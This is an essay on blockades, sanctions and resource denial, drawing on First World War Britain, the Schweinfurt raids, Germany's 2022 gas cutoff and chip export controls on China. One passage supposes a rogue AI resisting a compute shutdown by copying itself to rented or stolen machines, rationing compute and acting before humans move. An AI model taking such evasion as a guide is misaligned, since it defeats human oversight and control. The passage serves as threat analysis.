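# Blockades, sanctions and the denial of resources to adversaries who adapt

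## What resource denial is and how adversaries respond

Resource denial is any attempt, by force or by law, to weaken an opponent by cutting its supply of something it uses. Britain's navy kept food and fertiliser from Germany in the First World War. In the Second World War, American submarines sank ships carrying oil to Japan. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China. In each case a state or coalition (the denying side) chose a good, a plant or a transport link (the target) and tried to keep another party (the adversary) from using it.

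People often confuse the terms for these methods. *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025) distinguishes economic warfare from sanctions mainly by whether they are used in war or peace. Economic warfare is armed attack on an adversary's economy by blockade, bombing, minelaying or raids on merchant ships. Sanctions are legal restrictions on trade, finance or technology that governments impose in peacetime and enforce through courts and customs officers. A blockade is a naval operation that stops the ships of every nation from entering or leaving an enemy's ports or coast. Under the laws of war, the blockading state must declare it and commit enough force to make it effective. An embargo is a ban on trade in particular goods or with a particular country.

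Sanctions grew out of blockade. Many statesmen in 1919 believed that hunger in Germany had helped to defeat it, and wrote sanctions into the Covenant of the League of Nations, hoping the threat of economic isolation would keep the peace. The adversary may not respect the legal distinction between sanctions and blockade, though. Vladimir Putin called the first Western sanctions after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine "akin to a declaration of war".

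A denying side can target supplies or the money that pays for them. In the Napoleonic Wars, Broadberry and Harrison write, navies mostly blocked exports so that the enemy could not earn the gold to finance its war. By the two world wars, they had switched to blocking imports. Both methods are still used. Chip controls restrict a good, while sanctions on an oil exporter restrict its income. Both work slowly because an army already has its current guns and shells, and cutting off steel or cash affects only what it will have later. Economic warfare therefore has little point in a war that one side can win quickly.

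### Constraining, coercing and signalling

People who argue over whether sanctions "work" often have different aims in mind. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, distinguish three. The side imposing sanctions may want to coerce the adversary into a concession, such as holding an election or handing over a suspect. It may want to constrain the adversary by making some activity harder or more expensive, whether or not the adversary changes its mind. Freezing al-Qaeda's bank accounts, for example, could leave it with less to spend even though it was never likely to give up its cause in response. Or the side imposing sanctions may want to signal disapproval, both to the adversary and to anyone else tempted to do the same.

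How often sanctions are judged effective depends heavily on their aim. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report results from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a research group that studied the United Nations' targeted sanctions. Targeted sanctions fall on particular people, groups, sectors or regions, while comprehensive sanctions fall on a whole country (United Nations University, *UN Targeted Sanctions*, 2017). The consortium judged the UN's targeted sanctions effective 10% of the time at coercing and 27% of the time at constraining or signalling. Some of that gap may reflect an easier test, since a group can lose some of its money without conceding anything.

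Researchers disagree about how often sanctions succeed. A standard survey of 174 cases between 1915 and 2003 found at least partial success in a third of them. Harrison (2020) recounts in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* that the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed an earlier edition of the survey and put the true number of successes near zero.

Studies also differ on how long resource denial takes to work. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that about 40% of the sanctions that changed an adversary's behaviour did so in the first year, while more than 60% of those that failed had lasted more than three years. They explain that, given time, labour and capital move into other sectors, which reduces the harm. Part of the pattern must also be due to selection, because governments lift sanctions that have succeeded and keep those that have not. Broadberry and Harrison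 find no quick success in any of their main cases, and describe damage that builds up over years.

The two findings are more compatible than they seem. A threat can bring a quick concession from a small state without powerful friends, but the denying side has to wait for the burden of adjustment to grow when it faces a large adversary determined to fight on.

### The expectation of collapse

Before 1914 many well-informed people expected resource denial to work much faster. Jan Bloch, a Polish financier, made the fullest case in *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899). Bloch reasoned that modern rifles and fortifications would deadlock the armies, so the next war would be long and its outcome would depend on the people at home, who could not last. He compared every great state at war to a besieged city and concluded that "the ultimate decision is in the hands of famine". Germany's own wheat crop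 of 1895 would have left it without bread for 102 days of the year, and mobilisation would take at least half of the able-bodied men off its farms and fill its railways with troops. Britain grew only enough grain for three months' bread, and Bloch thought that a single enemy cruiser on a main trade route could sharply raise food prices.

Angell (1909), in *The Great Illusion*, asked a different question, whether conquest could pay, and answered that it could not. Angell argued that finance had tied the great cities together so closely that a German army looting the Bank of England would ruin German banks as well. This argument rested on the same picture of the economy as Bloch's. Angell wrote that a medieval village could lose touch with the world for months and hardly notice, but that a rail strike cutting off an English county for 48 hours would leave whole sections of its people facing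 famine. Angell concluded that war had become futile, a weaker claim than Bloch's that it had become impossible. The book sold two million copies. Maurice Hankey, a naval officer inside the British government, believed that the threat of blockade would be enough to deter Germany.

The shared belief was that complexity made an economy fragile. Cutting one link in a supply chain would cause a shock that grew as it moved down the chain, until the whole economy stopped.

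The war was evidence against this idea. Germany's naval leaders expected unrestricted submarine warfare to starve Britain into surrender within six months. The submarines sank a great deal of shipping, but British farmers ploughed up more land, the government rationed food, and people ate more bread and potatoes in place of meat and sugar, without loss of nutrition. Russia was the first of the powers to collapse, in 1917, after bread ran short in its capital. Bloch had thought it the safest because it was the least developed and grew a surplus of grain. Broadberry and Harrison conclude that rich and varied economies withstand attack better than poor ones because they can give up more before losing anything vital. The economist Mancur Olson later turned this point into a general argument about "essential" goods.

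Germany went hungry during the war, though it had previously imported only about a fifth of its calories. Broadberry and Harrison estimate that the wartime fall in its own food production was three to five times the loss of imports. They trace that fall to the German war effort, which took men and horses from the farms for the army and diverted machinery and nitrates to the war industries. For years after the war, people had attributed the hunger to the blockade. Bloch had foreseen that war would strip the farms, but he was wrong to expect a quick breakdown and to mistake complexity for weakness.

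### What adversaries did instead

Planners on the denying side often assumed that an adversary would either yield or put up with the damage. Broadberry and Harrison find that adversaries rarely did either. They list what happened instead:

- Retaliate in kind. Germany answered the British blockade with submarine attacks on Britain's own trade.
- Defend the supply. Britain hunted the submarines, and a generation later German fighters went up against Allied bombers.
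- Economise and substitute. South Africa built an industry to make synthetic oil.
- Reroute trade through third countries, or smuggle. Germany did the first in the opening months of the First World War; the Soviet bloc stole industrial secrets that the West would not sell.
- Find new allies. Italy drew closer to Germany after the League's sanctions of 1935, and Cuba turned to the Soviet Union.
- Conquer a new source. Japan tried to build a self-sufficient empire in East Asia.
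- Escalate, in the hope of winning before the shortages bite. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.
- Do any of these in advance. Germany, Italy and Japan all spent the 1930s reducing their need for imports because they expected a blockade.

An adversary's preparations make a denial campaign hard to judge, because part of the campaign's effect comes before it starts. An analyst who compares the adversary's economy just before and just after an embargo will miss the years of stockpiling and costly domestic production that the prospect of an embargo caused. Biersteker and van Bergeijk conclude that the denying side should move quickly and use measures the adversary has not seen before.

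Preparation can also backfire on the adversary. The three Axis powers began by eliminating the imports that they could most easily do without or make at home. Their remaining imports were increasingly goods that they could not produce at any price, such as oil and high-grade iron ore. Each remaining shipload therefore mattered more than before, even though the reduction in trade made them look stronger.

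All of these responses strained the blockaded economy, and Broadberry and Harrison warn against being disappointed when a blockade seems to have done nothing. Stocks run down, substitutes cost more, and each further round of saving is harder than the last. Governments, especially authoritarian ones, pushed the burden onto ordinary people and protected the army and the ruling circle. They could do this for years, until civilians had nothing left to give up.

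By then, however, the adversary was usually losing on the battlefield too, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the blockade from those of the armies. Broadberry and Harrison know of no long war that economic warfare won, or could have won, by itself. They chose their case studies partly for variety, so the studies are much better evidence of how these campaigns unfold than of how often they succeed.

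The campaigns that matter most here ran from 1914 to the present, and the last two are unfinished.

| Campaign | Dates | Good denied | Means | Main response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, First World War | 1914–19 | Food, nitrates, raw materials | Naval blockade, pressure on neutrals | Neutral trade, substitutes | Hunger, and defeat together with losses at the front |
| Schweinfurt | 1943 | Ball bearings | Bombing | Stocks, savings, substitutes | No measurable effect on essential war production |
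| German factories and oil plants | 1942–45 | Arms, synthetic fuel | Bombing | Repair, dispersal to small sites | Arms output rose until mid-1944; fuel then ran short |
| German railways and canals | 1944–45 | Transport | Bombing | Repair, rerouting | Helped to bring on economic collapse |
| Japan before Pearl Harbor | 1940–41 | Oil, scrap iron | Embargo | Attack on the denying side | A wider war |
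| Japanese shipping | 1942–45 | Oil and other imports | Submarines, mines | Shipbuilding, escorts | Trade with the occupied territories largely stopped |
| Rhodesia | 1965–79 | Oil, export markets | UN sanctions | Rerouting through neighbours | White rule lasted 14 years, then ended amid guerrilla war |
| South Africa | 1973–93 | Oil | Embargo | Synthetic oil, secret purchases | Higher costs; apartheid ended under many pressures |
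| Iran, Venezuela, Russia | Since 2018 | Income from oil | Sanctions | Tankers under concealed ownership | Oil kept moving, often at a discount |
| China | Since 2022 | Advanced AI chips | Export controls | Smuggling, rented computing, home-made chips | Unsettled |

### Computing power as a resource

The resource at stake in the Chinese case is compute, or computing power. Most of it comes from specialised chips that do enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. Companies install thousands of them in data centres, large buildings with heavy supplies of electricity and cooling. Developers need compute both to train models and to run them. In training, they run huge amounts of text and other data through a model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its answers improve. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running one copy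 of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks takes far fewer chips, although a service with millions of users needs a great many in total. The weights are a computer file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on other suitable machines without training it again. A shortage of new chips can therefore delay the next model while existing ones keep running.

Compute also comes up in discussions of a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control and resists attempts to stop it. Such a system could not run without chips and electricity. A handful of factories make the most advanced chips, and big data centres are hard to hide. People might therefore be able to deny it compute, and proposals range from switching off particular machines to much wider shutdowns.

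The aim would be to constrain the system, since people who had lost control of it could hardly count on winning concessions from it. But the argument resembles Bloch's argument about Britain, because both concern something complex that depends on a narrow set of supplies. Most of the responses on Broadberry and Harrison's list also have a plausible counterpart here. The system might copy itself to rented or stolen machines, save its compute for its highest priorities, use each chip more efficiently, or do all of this before anyone moved against it.

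To deny a good to any adversary, a planner must first estimate how much losing it would harm them. The planner must then choose a target, close the routes by which the adversary could buy the same good elsewhere, and foresee what they could use in its place. Once the campaign is under way, the denying side must do damage faster than the adversary can repair it, and judge whether the pressure will provoke an attack, as it did in 1941. A historical case illustrates each step well, and together they supply the questions to ask about plans for denying compute, first to China and then to a rogue AI.

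## Estimating what the loss of a good will cost

In a 1963 book on how Britain had fed itself through three major wars, Mancur Olson argued that no good is essential in itself. It is, in a line quoted in a commentary on the economics site VoxEU, "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". He therefore thought that planners estimating how badly a loss would hurt an adversary should not start from the good's general purpose. On his view, the fact that people need food to live and tanks need oil to move does not show that cutting off either would be decisive.

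People need grain to survive, but they also feed it to pigs and brew beer with it. When part of the supply disappears, they give up the least valuable use first, which economists call the marginal use. A country that loses a tenth of its grain can therefore produce less beer and pork without anyone having to starve.

Olson went further, arguing that in a well-integrated market economy, losing a pound's worth of food does about as much harm as losing a pound's worth of anything else. If a little more food were worth much more than a little more steel, buyers would bid up the price of food, and farmers would draw in labour and land until the gap closed. This shift of resources towards more important uses is called reallocation. The argument applies only to small losses and assumes that goods and workers can move.

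Many wartime analysts assumed the opposite. In their models, which were built on the economist Wassily Leontief's tables of which industries buy from which, every product required a fixed amount of each input. Halving the supply of ball bearings, for example, would halve the number of lorries that could be made. Olson objected that such models made the loss of any one input look crippling only because they ruled out substitution from the start.

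### How the cost grows

If a country uses 100 barrels of oil a day, has 900 in storage, and loses 30 a day to a blockade, its stores cover the shortfall for a month and nothing seems to change. When they run out, the government bans private motoring, which saves 15 barrels a day. To save the other 15, hauliers go back to horses. The horses need oats, which take land from wheat, so bread becomes more expensive even though the blockade has not stopped any food. If the blockade then takes another 10 barrels a day, the country has no stored oil left and no private motoring to ban, so tractors or the army must use less.

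Broadberry and Harrison derive a multi-period model from Olson's argument. In the first period, the economy covers its loss by drawing down stocks and cutting unimportant uses, and the war effort hardly suffers. In the second, it has smaller stocks and fewer unimportant uses left to cut, and the earlier substitutions have raised the cost of everything else. The cycle can repeat for as long as households will work harder and consume less. The same loss therefore does more damage to a country that has already absorbed several.

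### Putting a number on the loss

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, no amount of extra labour or machinery makes up for the missing good. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, put it into a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function. In a slightly simplified form it is:

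Y = [α·G^r + (1 − α)·X^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the economy's output, G is the quantity of the denied good, and X is the quantity of all other inputs. Each is measured as a fraction of its level before the cut, so all three start at 1. α (alpha) is the denied good's share of total costs before the cut, and r is only shorthand.

If the good makes up 4% of costs and the adversary loses 30% of it, then α is 0.04, G is 0.7 and X stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.1, r is −9. Raising 0.7 to the power −9 gives about 24.8, and multiplying by 0.04 gives 0.99. Adding 0.96 for the other inputs makes 1.95, and 1.95 to the power −1/9 is 0.93, so output falls by about 7%.

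At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes G^α × X^(1−α), and the loss is 1.4%. At an elasticity of zero, output equals the smaller of G and X, so it falls by the same 30% as G. The table gives the losses for other cuts, with the cost share still at 4%.

| Share of the good lost | Output lost, σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 20% |
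| 30% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 7% | 30% |
| 60% | 3.6% | 5.7% | 43% | 60% |
| 90% | 8.8% | 26% | 86% | 90% |

The column for 0.1 illustrates Olson's point. Losing the first tenth of the supply reduces the economy's output by 0.7%, and losing the third tenth reduces it by more than six times as much.

Nobody knows σ very precisely in advance, and when σ is low, small errors in it greatly change the estimated loss. A 30% cut causes a 7% loss if σ is 0.1, but a 17% loss if σ is 0.05. Anyone estimating how much a loss of chips would slow AI research has the same problem, because σ between compute and research effort is also uncertain.

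The input's share of costs also matters, unless the elasticity is exactly zero. Moll and colleagues calculate that, at an elasticity of 0.05, losing 20% of an input lowers output by 2.7% if the input makes up 1% of costs and by 4.5% if it makes up 2%.

In a published comment on their paper, the economist James Hamilton points out another weakness. The formula holds X at 1, which assumes that every worker and machine stays busy and so rules out a recession. Hamilton argues that much of the harm from past oil shocks came from idle workers and machines, as drivers facing higher petrol prices stopped buying large cars and left car workers idle. The formula is best read as an estimate of the cost of the shortage itself, excluding the additional cost of any slump.

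### Time and stocks

The elasticity of substitution tends to rise with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. The operator of a gas-fired glass furnace can do almost nothing about a shortage tomorrow, but given some months can convert the furnace to fuel oil, as one German firm did. Substitution is also easier for a whole economy than for a single factory, because customers can switch to other products or import the finished product. A country may therefore be able to manage without a good even if engineers are right that their plant cannot.

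A stockpile provides some of that time. The number of months it lasts is its size, in months of normal use, divided by the fraction of supply lost, so a three-month stockpile fills a 30% gap for ten months. If the elasticity doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 over those ten months, the loss when the stockpile runs out is about 3% of output instead of 7%.

The longer a good is denied, the more time the adversary has to redesign and retool, but the more it uses up whatever it cannot replace. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether the denying side can keep reducing the supply.

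### Britain under submarine blockade, 1917–18

Britain grew only 35% of its food before the First World War, so it should have been the country most likely to starve quickly. The German navy sank merchant ships without warning for a few months in 1915, until protests from the United States and other neutral countries led Germany to stop. It resumed on 1 February 1917, expecting to sink up to 600,000 tons of shipping a month. In April its submarines sank more than 850,000 tons. *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (Broadberry and Vonyó, 2025) traces the measures that kept Britain fed.

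Some responses to the submarine campaign reduced the loss of shipping. The navy began to gather merchant ships into convoys. A convoy was about as hard to find in the Atlantic as a single ship, and destroyers could escort it. Of 16,693 sailings in convoy between May 1917 and the end of the war, submarines torpedoed 102. Monthly sinkings fell below 300,000 tons by September 1917. American shipyards helped replace the lost ships, and from May 1918 the Allies and neutrals were launching more tonnage than they lost.

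The government also increased the amount each ship delivered. A ship can make several trips to Canada for wheat in the time one trip to Australia takes, so officials moved purchases to the North Atlantic. North America supplied 25% of British imports by value in 1914, 37% in 1916 and 49% in 1918. The rise up to 1916 mostly replaced trade with the enemy and occupied Belgium, while the rise after that came largely from the shipping policy. Extra labour battalions at the docks shortened ships' time in port.

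Even so, imports fell from 44.3 million tons in 1916 to 37.3 million in 1917. Much of this was deliberate. The War Cabinet had set out to save 500,000 tons a month by keeping out goods the country could do without, and it saved about 580,000. Cutting back on building reduced the need for bulky timber and iron, and limiting exports reduced the need for the raw materials used in exported goods.

At home, the Board of Agriculture had farmers plough up pasture, because an acre of wheat or potatoes feeds more people than an acre of grass under cattle. Parliament guaranteed minimum grain prices to make the change worthwhile for farmers. Between 1916 and 1918 the wheat harvest rose from 1.6 to 2.4 million tons and the potato crop from 3.0 to 5.4 million, while pork output fell by more than two-thirds.

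Before the First World War, the average British diet provided 3,442 calories a day per adult-male equivalent, a measure that counts women and children as fractions of a working man. It provided 3,320 in 1917 and 3,358 in 1918, against an estimated need of 3,300. People got 45% fewer calories from butchers' meat and 13% more from flour. Some people may have gone short in 1917, when the average was only 20 calories above the requirement, though Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, finds no deaths from hunger in Britain.

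This is good evidence for Olson, but total imports fell by only 16%, so the blockade doesn't show what a deep cut would do. The Second World War came closer to one, with food imports in 1942 running at half their rate in the war's first nine months. According to VoxEU, calories per person still stayed roughly constant.

The other reservation is that Britain made some of the savings by running down its capital and the fertility of its soil. Net investment had averaged £77 million a year before the war but was already minus £28 million in 1916, so Britain was wearing out buildings and machines faster than it replaced them. Broadberry and Vonyó also credit much of the 1918 harvest to fertility that had built up under old grassland, which farmers could not draw on indefinitely. Britain would probably have been less able to adapt if the blockade had lasted several more years.

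A country's dependence on imports is a poor guide to how much it will suffer from losing some of them. Germany relied far less than Britain on imported food but fared much worse, mostly because mobilisation had stripped its farms of resources. Harrison adds that Britain could also adapt more easily, because its people started from a richer diet and could give up more before they had to cut back on bread, and its farmers had more spare land to plough.

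### Germany without Russian gas, 2022

The German gas case is unusual because economists published their estimates before the loss happened. Russia supplied about 55% of Germany's gas when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 7 March, in a paper written in ten days, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight co-authors forecast that an immediate cutoff would reduce Germany's output in the first year by 1 to 3% compared with no cutoff. Their largest modelled loss was 2.3%, which they rounded up to 3% to allow for effects they had left out, such as falling consumer demand.

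Industry leaders expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans wanted "to destroy our entire economy". Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations estimated the loss at 6 to 12% or slightly more. Germany's central bank, which had no such sponsor, estimated it at about 5%. The fear was that shortages would cascade, so that without gas there would be no glass, without glass no bottles, and without bottles no medicines.

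Russia reduced the flow of gas in June 2022 and stopped it at the end of August. German output still grew by nearly 2% over the year, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. These figures make the highest forecasts very hard to believe, because a 12% loss would fit them only if Germany had been on course to grow by about 12%. They do not prove the 1 to 3% forecast right, since nobody can observe the economy that would have existed with Russian gas.

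According to Moll and colleagues, the end of Russian supplies removed gas equal to 41% of normal consumption between July 2022 and March 2023. Extra supplies from other countries, led by Norway, replaced 33 percentage points of that. Consumption fell by 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Some of the gas went into refilling storage. BASF cut production of ammonia, which takes a great deal of gas, and imported it from plants abroad, including its own in the United States. The company told investors that its main site could keep running on half its usual gas, which suggests that planners should consider what firms tell shareholders as well as what they tell ministers.

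Bachmann and co-authors also used spending on gas to approximate the loss without knowing the elasticity. If buyers cannot replace a good, they bid up its price, and its share of national spending rises. Bachmann and co-authors multiplied the average of the old and new spending shares by the cut, measured in logarithms. They assumed that a 30% cut would raise gas from 1.2% of spending to 4.8%. The average share is then 3%, the logarithm of 0.7 is about −0.36, and the loss is about 1%. The share later did roughly quadruple, from about 1% to 4%.

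The weather is another possible explanation for the mild outcome, but it accounts for only a small part of the saving. Moll and colleagues compare 2022 with the long-run warming trend and attribute 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours saved, or about 13%, to mild temperatures. Measured against the plain average of the previous ten years, the same method would attribute about a fifth of the saving to the weather.

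The effect of government money is harder to dismiss. The German government paid households and firms according to their past gas use, so anyone who burned less still saved the full market price. This protected the incentive to economise but moved part of the cost to taxpayers. Germans were also paying foreign suppliers much more for less gas, and the economist Hans-Werner Sinn complained that gross domestic product does not record this loss. Moll and colleagues answer that the original forecast also covered national expenditure, which does.

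German production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, paper and metals fell by close to 20%. These industries made up about 16% of industrial production, so the direct loss was around 3% of the total. Other industries declined only slightly, so the losses did not cascade. But a denying side that cared particularly about chemicals, for example because they go into explosives, would have counted this as a success.

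It also helped that the cutoff came at the end of August, not in spring as the forecast had assumed. Moll and colleagues calculate that without the Russian gas that arrived from April onwards, German stores would have ended the winter 25% full instead of 65%, which would still have been enough if everything else had stayed the same.

Hamilton's explanation, that Germany passed much of the shortage on to others, is a reason for caution in applying the case to blockades. Germany's gross pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but its net imports fell by only about 2 billion because it re-exported far less. Neighbouring countries burned less gas, and tankers of liquefied gas diverted to Europe because Europeans outbid other customers. A blockaded country would not have the access to the world market that Germany had throughout.

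### When the loss does cripple

Substitution protects an economy less as the cut approaches the whole supply, because the most important uses of a good are the last to go. In the table, an economy with an elasticity of 0.1 escapes most of the effect of a 30% cut but almost none of the effect of a 90% cut. Olson acknowledged this limit and gave the example of German fuel in 1944–45, after the loss of Romania's oilfields and repeated bombing of the synthetic oil plants.

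A smaller loss can do serious damage if it comes suddenly and there is no stock. At a Brookings Institution discussion of the gas paper in 2023, the economist Benjamin Harris asked why the recent semiconductor shortage had hurt production so much more than the loss of Russian gas. The discussion left the question open, but the time needed to replace the lost supply is plausibly part of the answer. A gas buyer can outbid someone for a cargo within weeks, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build, and carmakers can't finish cars without control chips.

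The argument is also weak where people have already made the easy savings. A poor country has few luxuries to give up, and a country that has spent years preparing for a blockade may have already cut them, as the Axis powers did with their imports in the 1930s. In such countries, even the marginal use of the good is vital. This would normally show up in market prices, since a scarce, badly needed good becomes expensive and its share of costs rises. But governments under blockade usually control prices, so a planner who takes α from the official figures will underestimate the loss.

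## Choosing the target: the Schweinfurt ball-bearing raids

Because a bomber force cannot destroy a whole economy at once, American planners in the Second World War looked for a single product that German industry could not do without and that came from a few factories. In 1943 they thought they had found it in the ball bearing, a ring of hard steel balls that lets a shaft turn with little friction. The Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, twice bombed the plants at Schweinfurt in Bavaria that year, where about half of Germany's bearings were made. It lost 120 bombers on those two days, and German arms production continued.

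### Why ball bearings

In December 1942 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, asked for a study of how quickly bombing would wear down the German war effort. The job went to a new Committee of Operations Analysts, whose members included a banker from J. P. Morgan, a historian and several intelligence officers. The air force's official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, says the committee had nobody with special competence in industrial engineering or management.

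The committee's method was still sensible. For each of 19 industries, it tried to estimate the minimum the German forces needed, how much German-controlled Europe could produce, and what stocks and substitutes existed. It also studied how well the plants would withstand bombing, how large a force the attack would need, and how soon the loss would affect soldiers at the front. The delay mattered because the Allies planned to invade France in spring 1944, too soon for attacks on steel mills to affect the fighting.

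Bearings came second on the committee's list, behind fighter aircraft and ahead of oil. Almost every machine with fast-moving parts needed them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Back to Schweinfurt* counts more than 1,000 in a typical aircraft engine and 47 in an 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun. According to Air Force Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010), the German aviation industry alone used 2.4 million a month. The committee believed that only the larger plants could make a full range of bearings, and that smaller firms therefore could not easily replace what Schweinfurt lost. It expected the effects to begin within a month. The bombing plan that followed aimed to eliminate 76% of bearing output.

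Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, had the same worry. World History Encyclopedia's *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids* quotes his recollection of warning Hitler in September 1942 that the Schweinfurt plants were crucial, after which Hitler ordered more anti-aircraft guns for the town.

But some of the committee's case was guesswork. American and British experts believed that stockpiling bearings in quantity was impractical and that Germany had not done it. The committee also studied American factories, assuming that German ones worked in much the same way. That assumption was wrong for machine tools, at least. American firms replaced their tools often and kept few spares, while German firms treated their tools as long-term investments and had built up a comfortable reserve.

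The British Air Ministry had been warier. In 1939 it accepted that industries have "vital spots", but warned that a country organised for war could often make an essential product by another process or in another factory. Even so, in 1943 the British Ministry of Economic Warfare broadly agreed with the committee about bearings.

### The raids of August and October 1943

British bombers flew at night and, as Harrison explains, could find nothing smaller than a town. The Americans, who flew by day, therefore took on the attacks on particular factories. American fighters did not yet have the range to escort the bombers to Schweinfurt.

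On 17 August the Eighth Air Force sent 376 B-17s, four-engined bombers with crews of ten. Some went to Schweinfurt and the rest to an aircraft factory at Regensburg. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, German fighters attacked both groups almost continuously, and 60 bombers, 16% of those sent, did not come back.

The bombers scored 80 hits on Schweinfurt's two main bearing plants. At one of them, Kugelfischer, they destroyed or damaged 663 machines. Output from its ball department fell from 140 tons in July to 69 in August and 50 in September, and did not start to recover until November. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), working from the industry's records, put September bearing production across Schweinfurt at 35% of its pre-raid level.

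On 6 September the Americans also sent more than 300 bombers to attack bearing and aircraft factories around Stuttgart, but bad weather hid the targets. They bombed whatever else they could find and lost 45 aircraft.

The Eighth Air Force returned to Schweinfurt on 14 October with 291 bombers, of which 228 reached the target. After the escort turned back near Aachen, German fighters broke up the formations with rockets and then shot down the stragglers. The Americans lost another 60 bombers, a fifth of those sent. According to the Air University History Office's *‘Black Thursday’* (2018), 600 men were killed or captured, and 17 of the bombers that got home were damaged beyond repair.

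The bombing was accurate, with 88 direct hits on factory buildings, but it damaged only about 10% of the machines. Allied analysts estimated that Germany had lost more than half of its capacity to make bearings, and Arnold told reporters, "Now we have got Schweinfurt." Aerial photographs show damage to roofs much better than damage to the machines underneath.

### How Germany coped

German factories began by drawing on their stocks. A 1945 report reproduced on the military history website EUCMH (2022) found that makers of aircraft engines could not replace bearings with anything else on a large scale, but had large stocks of them. One store near Magdeburg had enough of every type to last several months. Misjudging these stocks was probably the committee's most serious mistake. If Schweinfurt normally made half of Germany's bearings, and its output fell to 35% of normal while other plants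 carried on, the country lost about a third of its supply. A three-month stock would cover that gap for about nine months.

Engineers also redesigned equipment to use simpler bearings, or types that were still plentiful. Olson later argued that this was possible because bearings had been so abundant before the raids that German firms used them in many places where they were not essential. Buyers also looked for finished bearings in Sweden and Switzerland, neutral countries whose factories the Allies could not simply bomb. According to the official history, simpler bearings and foreign purchases spared Germany the dire consequences that would normally follow such a raid.

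To speed up repairs, the government appointed a bearings commissioner with unlimited priority in requisitioning men and materials. The bombs had done far more damage to buildings than to machines, a pattern the American survey found at many bombed plants, so a factory that had lost its roof could often restart quite soon.

The commissioner also dispersed production. The official history estimates that German industries in 1943 lost as much output through reorganising as through the early bombing. Harrison adds that dispersed plants lost the savings of large-scale production and relied more on the railways, so they had to keep bigger stocks. But bearings no longer came from one convenient target, and despite further raids in 1944, output was back to its old level by that autumn.

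### How far to trust the bombing surveys

The American survey found no evidence that the attacks on the bearing industry had "any measurable effect on essential war production". The survey was well placed to detect such an effect. The Secretary of War set it up in November 1944 with posts for 300 civilians and 850 military staff, and its directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. Its teams followed close behind the advancing armies, inspected several hundred plants and cities, questioned thousands of Germans and collected company records, some of which had been hidden in barns and coffins, but they could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory.

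The survey also contained some conclusions that the air force did not want to hear. Carl Spaatz, the wartime head of the American strategic bombers, supposedly refused to read the survey, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (2008).

The British ran their own survey, with about a tenth of the staff and less independence. Its lead author, Solly Zuckerman, had been responsible for the wartime plan to bomb the railways of occupied France, so he was judging a campaign in which he had taken sides. The government kept the report secret until 1956. Harrison nevertheless thinks its statistics were better in places than those of the Americans, who relied more on expert opinion. For example, the British compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had largely escaped. Total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7% short of the others, but war production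 fell only 6% short, which suggests that German officials had shifted much of the loss onto civilians.

A finding of "no measurable effect" does not rule out an effect. Harrison points out that nobody has built a model of the German war economy that could estimate its output without the raids. Arms output more than tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944, but it stopped growing from the summer of 1943 until early 1944, just when bearings were scarcest. The historian Adam Tooze attributes the pause to British bombing of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. A modest loss from the bearing shortage could have gone unnoticed during that pause, but the collapse the planners had hoped for would have been visible.

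According to both surveys, Germany left much of its industry idle for most of the war, a view that later historians have criticised. If those historians are right, Germany's easy recovery is harder to explain, but the plants' records still show that it happened.

### Would more raids have worked?

Speer told Allied interrogators in July 1945 that destroying the bearing industry would have brought arms production to "a complete standstill" within four months, and in some important fields within two to eight weeks, if the attacks had come fast enough to prevent rebuilding (transcript also on EUCMH, 2022). This is consistent with the American survey's assessment that prompt further raids might have made the shortage critical.

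There are reasons to discount Speer's testimony. He was a prisoner talking to his captors, and Harrison doubts both the factual basis for another of his claims, about how much output Germany lost to bombing, and his motives for making it. Speer had been in charge of armaments during the recovery, so a story of narrow escape made him look good. It is also hard to see how important industries could have stopped within weeks when engine makers had months of bearings in stock.

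Four months is more plausible. If the Allies had cut output by 76%, as they planned, a three-month stock would have lasted about four months. But to do that, they would have had to hit plants well beyond Schweinfurt and keep them all shut.

Keeping the plants shut for four months might have taken the Eighth Air Force six raids, one every three weeks. In September 1943 it had an average of 373 heavy bombers and crews fit for combat, and it lost 148 in six days in October. At the loss rate of 14 October, a force without replacements would have shrunk to half its original size after three raids and to a quarter after six.

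Replacements did arrive, and the Americans would have lost about 360 bombers in six such raids, compared with more than 18,000 aircraft in the whole European war. Those losses would have been justified if Arnold had known that the raids would stop German arms production. He could not know that, and the Allies also needed their bombers to help defeat the German fighter force before the invasion, so suspending the deep raids was reasonable given what commanders knew.

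The bombers stayed away because of their losses, but also because many officers thought the job was done. On 18 November the British Ministry of Home Security advised that the bearing plants were ready for "practically immediate re-attack", but the plan being prepared for the next big offensive left them out. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, few people in 1943 understood that major targets needed hitting again every few weeks. The bombers went back in February 1944, once long-range escorts were available, but by then Germany had dispersed the industry.

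### What a planner could have checked

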